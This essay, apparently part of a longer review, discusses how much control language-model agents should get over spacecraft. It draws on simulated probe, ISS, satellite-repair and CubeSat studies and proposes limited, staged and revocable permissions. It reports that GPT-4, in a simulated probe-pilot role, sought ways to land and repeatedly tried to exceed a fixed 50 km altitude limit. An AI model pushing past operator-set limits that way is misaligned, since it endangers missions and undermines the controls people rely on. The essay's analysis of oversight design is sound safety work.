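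A simple rule worked better than the model's judgement. The flight software refused any manoeuvre that would take the probe below 50 km, and this limit held in every run, even though GPT-4 searched the available commands for ways to land and in some runs repeatedly tried to go lower. Maranto had given the model the riskiest of three possible roles, the "pilot". A "scientist" would only choose what to observe, and a "supervisor" would watch ordinary flight software and intervene when it failed. He suggests that language models might be ready for these smaller roles sooner.

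GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their failures reveal little about what current models can do. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports more recent tests with simulated drones, in which most of 22 models completed take-off, surveys and return flights nearly every time. One safety test counted as a success if either the model or the surrounding software prevented a dangerous flight. That is the right measure of the whole system's safety, but it does not show how often the model would have gone ahead with the flight without that software.

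#### On the International Space Station

In *ASTREA*, Mousist (2025) ran a language model as part of a control system on a computer mounted outside the International Space Station's Columbus laboratory in September 2025. The system had to keep the computer working as hard as possible without exceeding 57°C. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, changed the speed of the computer's processor cores and turned them on or off. The language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, adjusted only one setting, which governed how readily the controller tried new strategies.

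In a ground laboratory, the language model's advice cut the average number of overheating events in 24 hours from 89 to 51. In the first trial in orbit, its advice made things worse. The model reviewed the controller's performance every 15 minutes but could take up to eight minutes to respond. The station passed from full sunlight into darkness and back every 90 minutes, so some of the advice was out of date when it arrived.

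| Arrangement in orbit | Average overheating events | Average processor use |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 66 | 40% |
| With the model, every 15 minutes | 82 | 23% |
| With the model, every 90 minutes | 22 | 48% |

Matching the reviews to the orbit solved the problem, because conditions on one orbit were a good predictor of conditions on the next. The rise from 66 to 82 could be due to chance, since results varied widely between runs, but the improvement at 90 minutes was much larger. Mousist concludes that language models should not intervene in real time unless they respond much faster than the process they control.

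ASTREA acted in space without anyone approving each change, but it chose from a short list of changes to one setting, on a computer whose overheating did not endanger the station. It is therefore good evidence for using a language model inside bounded automation, but very little evidence for giving an agent access to a spacecraft's whole command system. It also weakens the signal-delay argument for autonomy, since an onboard model that takes eight minutes to respond is too slow for the most urgent faults.

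#### Newer trials in 2026

The most impressive recent result comes from *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which created faults in programs running on 16 to 64 simulated satellites and gave agents on the ground ten minutes to fix them. The agents, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, read the source code, wrote repairs and tested them. Each repair went to the satellites as soon as it passed the tests. The agents restored 192 of 224 faulty programs.

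This goes beyond what fixed rules can do. Of the 224 faults, 84 needed only a restart or a restored setting, and 140 needed new code. A recovery system based on a table of prepared responses fixed 36, exactly the number of restart-or-restore faults in the three simulations where the satellites' communications gateway was working. It could not write code, and it fixed nothing when the gateway had failed. The agents repaired the gateway, using fixes that nobody could have put in a table in advance, and then reached the satellites behind it.

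Luo and colleagues also measured the effect of delay by rerunning the experiment with the same code repairs but holding them all back until the agents had finished evaluating the last one. In one simulation, the number of restored programs fell from 32 to 8 because the radio contact had ended. Human approval could have a similar effect if it took as long. However, the researchers chose the ten-minute deadline, and many real software faults can wait for the next contact.

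The results also do not show that the agents could safely repair a satellite unsupervised. In the hardest simulation, they fixed only 32 of 64 programs. The repairs passed 16 checks on each program and caused no new failures that the tests could detect, but tests can miss failures in functions nobody thought to test. One important protection was a separate program on each satellite that installed the repairs and checked the results. The agents could not break this program by writing a bad repair for another.

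PHOENIX, the CubeSat proposal, would give a small onboard model much more freedom. When the model finds a fault, the software first searches a memory of past faults. If it finds a close enough match, it applies the stored repair at once. Otherwise the model works out a repair, applies it and stores it. Islam and Moraliyage say the memory holds repairs that worked, but their published procedure has no step that checks whether a repair worked before storing it.

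In the battery example, a false trip and a short circuit can produce nearly the same readings. If the model correctly reconnected a battery after a false trip, the software might match a later short circuit to that stored case and reconnect the battery in microseconds, without further reasoning. The researchers estimate that 62% of faults would match an earlier one. That figure measures how often faults resemble each other, not how often the earlier repair would work, and the researchers report no tests of actual repairs.

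Some AI systems reached orbit in 2026, but with different jobs. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports that on 16 April the model Gemma 3 classified and described images aboard a satellite. This shows that a modern model can run in orbit, but Gemma 3 had no control over the flight. In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian site iXBT that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a US military satellite, and SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) announced an in-orbit test of an "AI pilot". Neither outlet identifies a language model, and a neural network that steers a satellite need not be one.

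### Would surpassing people and settling responsibility be enough?

Di and colleagues expect reliable, fully automated agents once language models surpass human abilities and someone has resolved who is responsible. They envision an agent that looks after one or more spacecraft, builds its own simulation from the design documents, and improves its own fault detectors. People then give it access to the spacecraft's systems, and it sends the repair commands itself.

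Neither condition is necessary for every kind of autonomy. A circuit breaker can't judge a battery as well as an engineer can, but nobody wants it to wait for approval before it trips. ASTREA's small model was probably worse at thermal engineering than its designer. Both could act alone because they had few possible actions and somebody had limited the damage they could do.

The conditions are also insufficient for a general-purpose agent, because a claim that an agent surpasses people is usually about average performance. A model might diagnose 99% of faults correctly when the best experts manage 95%. If the experts' mistakes mostly delay a repair and the model's mostly destroy a satellite, the model is still the worse choice. Copies of a model can also fail at the same time across a whole constellation. An operator would need to compare the losses from errors as well as accuracy, on faults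 new to both the people and the model.

Deciding who is responsible for losses would make them less likely only if it gave someone both a reason and the means to prevent them.

Of the researchers' three reasons for excluding autonomous agents today, only reliability and responsibility reappear as conditions for allowing them. People would hand over the third, human control, once those conditions are met. That may be reasonable, but operators still have to decide how much control to hand over and how to take it back.

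*Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in satellite constellations, describes a more useful arrangement. The language model proposes a series of actions, and conventional tools check whether they are physically feasible. Either the flight software or a human operator gives final authorisation, depending on the action's safety class, which people define in advance. The model does not assign these classes, so safety does not depend on its correctly identifying which commands need approval.

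In the battery case, a fixed rule could let the agent turn off a camera or a spare radio without asking. Reconnecting a battery would need approval whenever the ground could respond in time. Otherwise, the agent might reconnect the battery only after separate software had checked for a short circuit, for example by first sending a tiny current through the line. If the check failed or the hardware could not perform it, the satellite would enter safe mode. The agent would still make choices, but only within limits that do not depend on its judgement.

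Together with the earlier examples, this suggests a better set of conditions than the original two:

- Software that the agent cannot change limits it to a fixed list of actions.
- Waiting for a person would be riskier than letting the agent act, or a wrong action would be cheap to undo.
- Tests cover the action under the conditions in which the agent may take it.
- Everyone knows whether the agent or the controller prevails if they disagree.
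- A named person can withdraw the permission, and the system remains safe without the agent.

Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres probably meet most of these conditions, though outsiders cannot judge the tests. A language model that turns off spare equipment could meet them fairly soon. An agent with free access to every command would fail the first condition, however capable it was. It would also struggle to meet the third because it could take so many possible actions.

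### Handing over authority in stages

Operators do not have to choose once and for all between approval and autonomy. Utah is trying a gradual handover in medicine, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, and a satellite operator could adapt the same stages:

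| Stage | Utah pilot | Possible version for a battery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | A controller approves every command |
| Review afterwards | A physician reviews each decision later, up to the 500th patient | The agent turns off spare equipment by itself, and a controller reviews each case; reconnecting a battery still needs approval |
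| Sampling | A physician checks a weekly sample | Controllers check a weekly sample of routine cases and every unusual one |

The pilot works as a model because it limits what the AI may do at every stage. As the AI earns trust, people check its work less, but they do not give it access to stronger drugs. An operator could likewise decide separately how closely to check an agent and what it may control, so that a good record with cameras and radios would never be enough on its own to give the agent control of the battery switches.

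The numbers provide only modest evidence. If the physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or as high as 0.6% if they found none in 500. These limits hold only if the physicians notice every error. Such error rates may be acceptable for a mild skin treatment, but they would not be for a command that can destroy a satellite.

Weekly samples have a similar limit. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions and someone checks 20 decisions a week, it would take 50 weeks on average for a mistake to appear in the sample. Sampling is good at detecting a sudden decline, such as one after a software update, but can easily miss a rare and dangerous error.

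Reviewing decisions afterwards is also better suited to actions that people can undo. A doctor who spots an unsuitable cream the next day can tell the patient to stop using it, but a satellite may already have failed by the time a controller reviews a bad battery command. Actions that nobody can undo should therefore skip the stage in which the agent acts freely and people look for mistakes later. They can move directly from human approval to tested automatic checks.

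A count of cases is also a poor measure for satellites. At one power fault per satellite per year, an operator with three satellites would wait 33 years for its first 100 cases. An operator with 42,000 satellites would see 100 cases in less than a day, but most might be the same fault in the same batch of hardware. Counting kinds of fault would make more sense, as would adding simulated faults, including short circuits and failed sensors. Progress on one kind would not carry over to another. The operator would also have to repeat at least part of the process after changing the model.

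Permission must be as easy to withdraw as to grant. California was able to bar Waymo from freeways without stopping its rides on city streets because freeway driving is a separate and recognisable part of the job. Similarly, if an agent wrongly reconnected a battery, a satellite operator could again require human approval for battery commands while the agent continued to manage the cameras. This is possible only if the permissions were separate from the start and enough controllers can still diagnose a battery without the agent.
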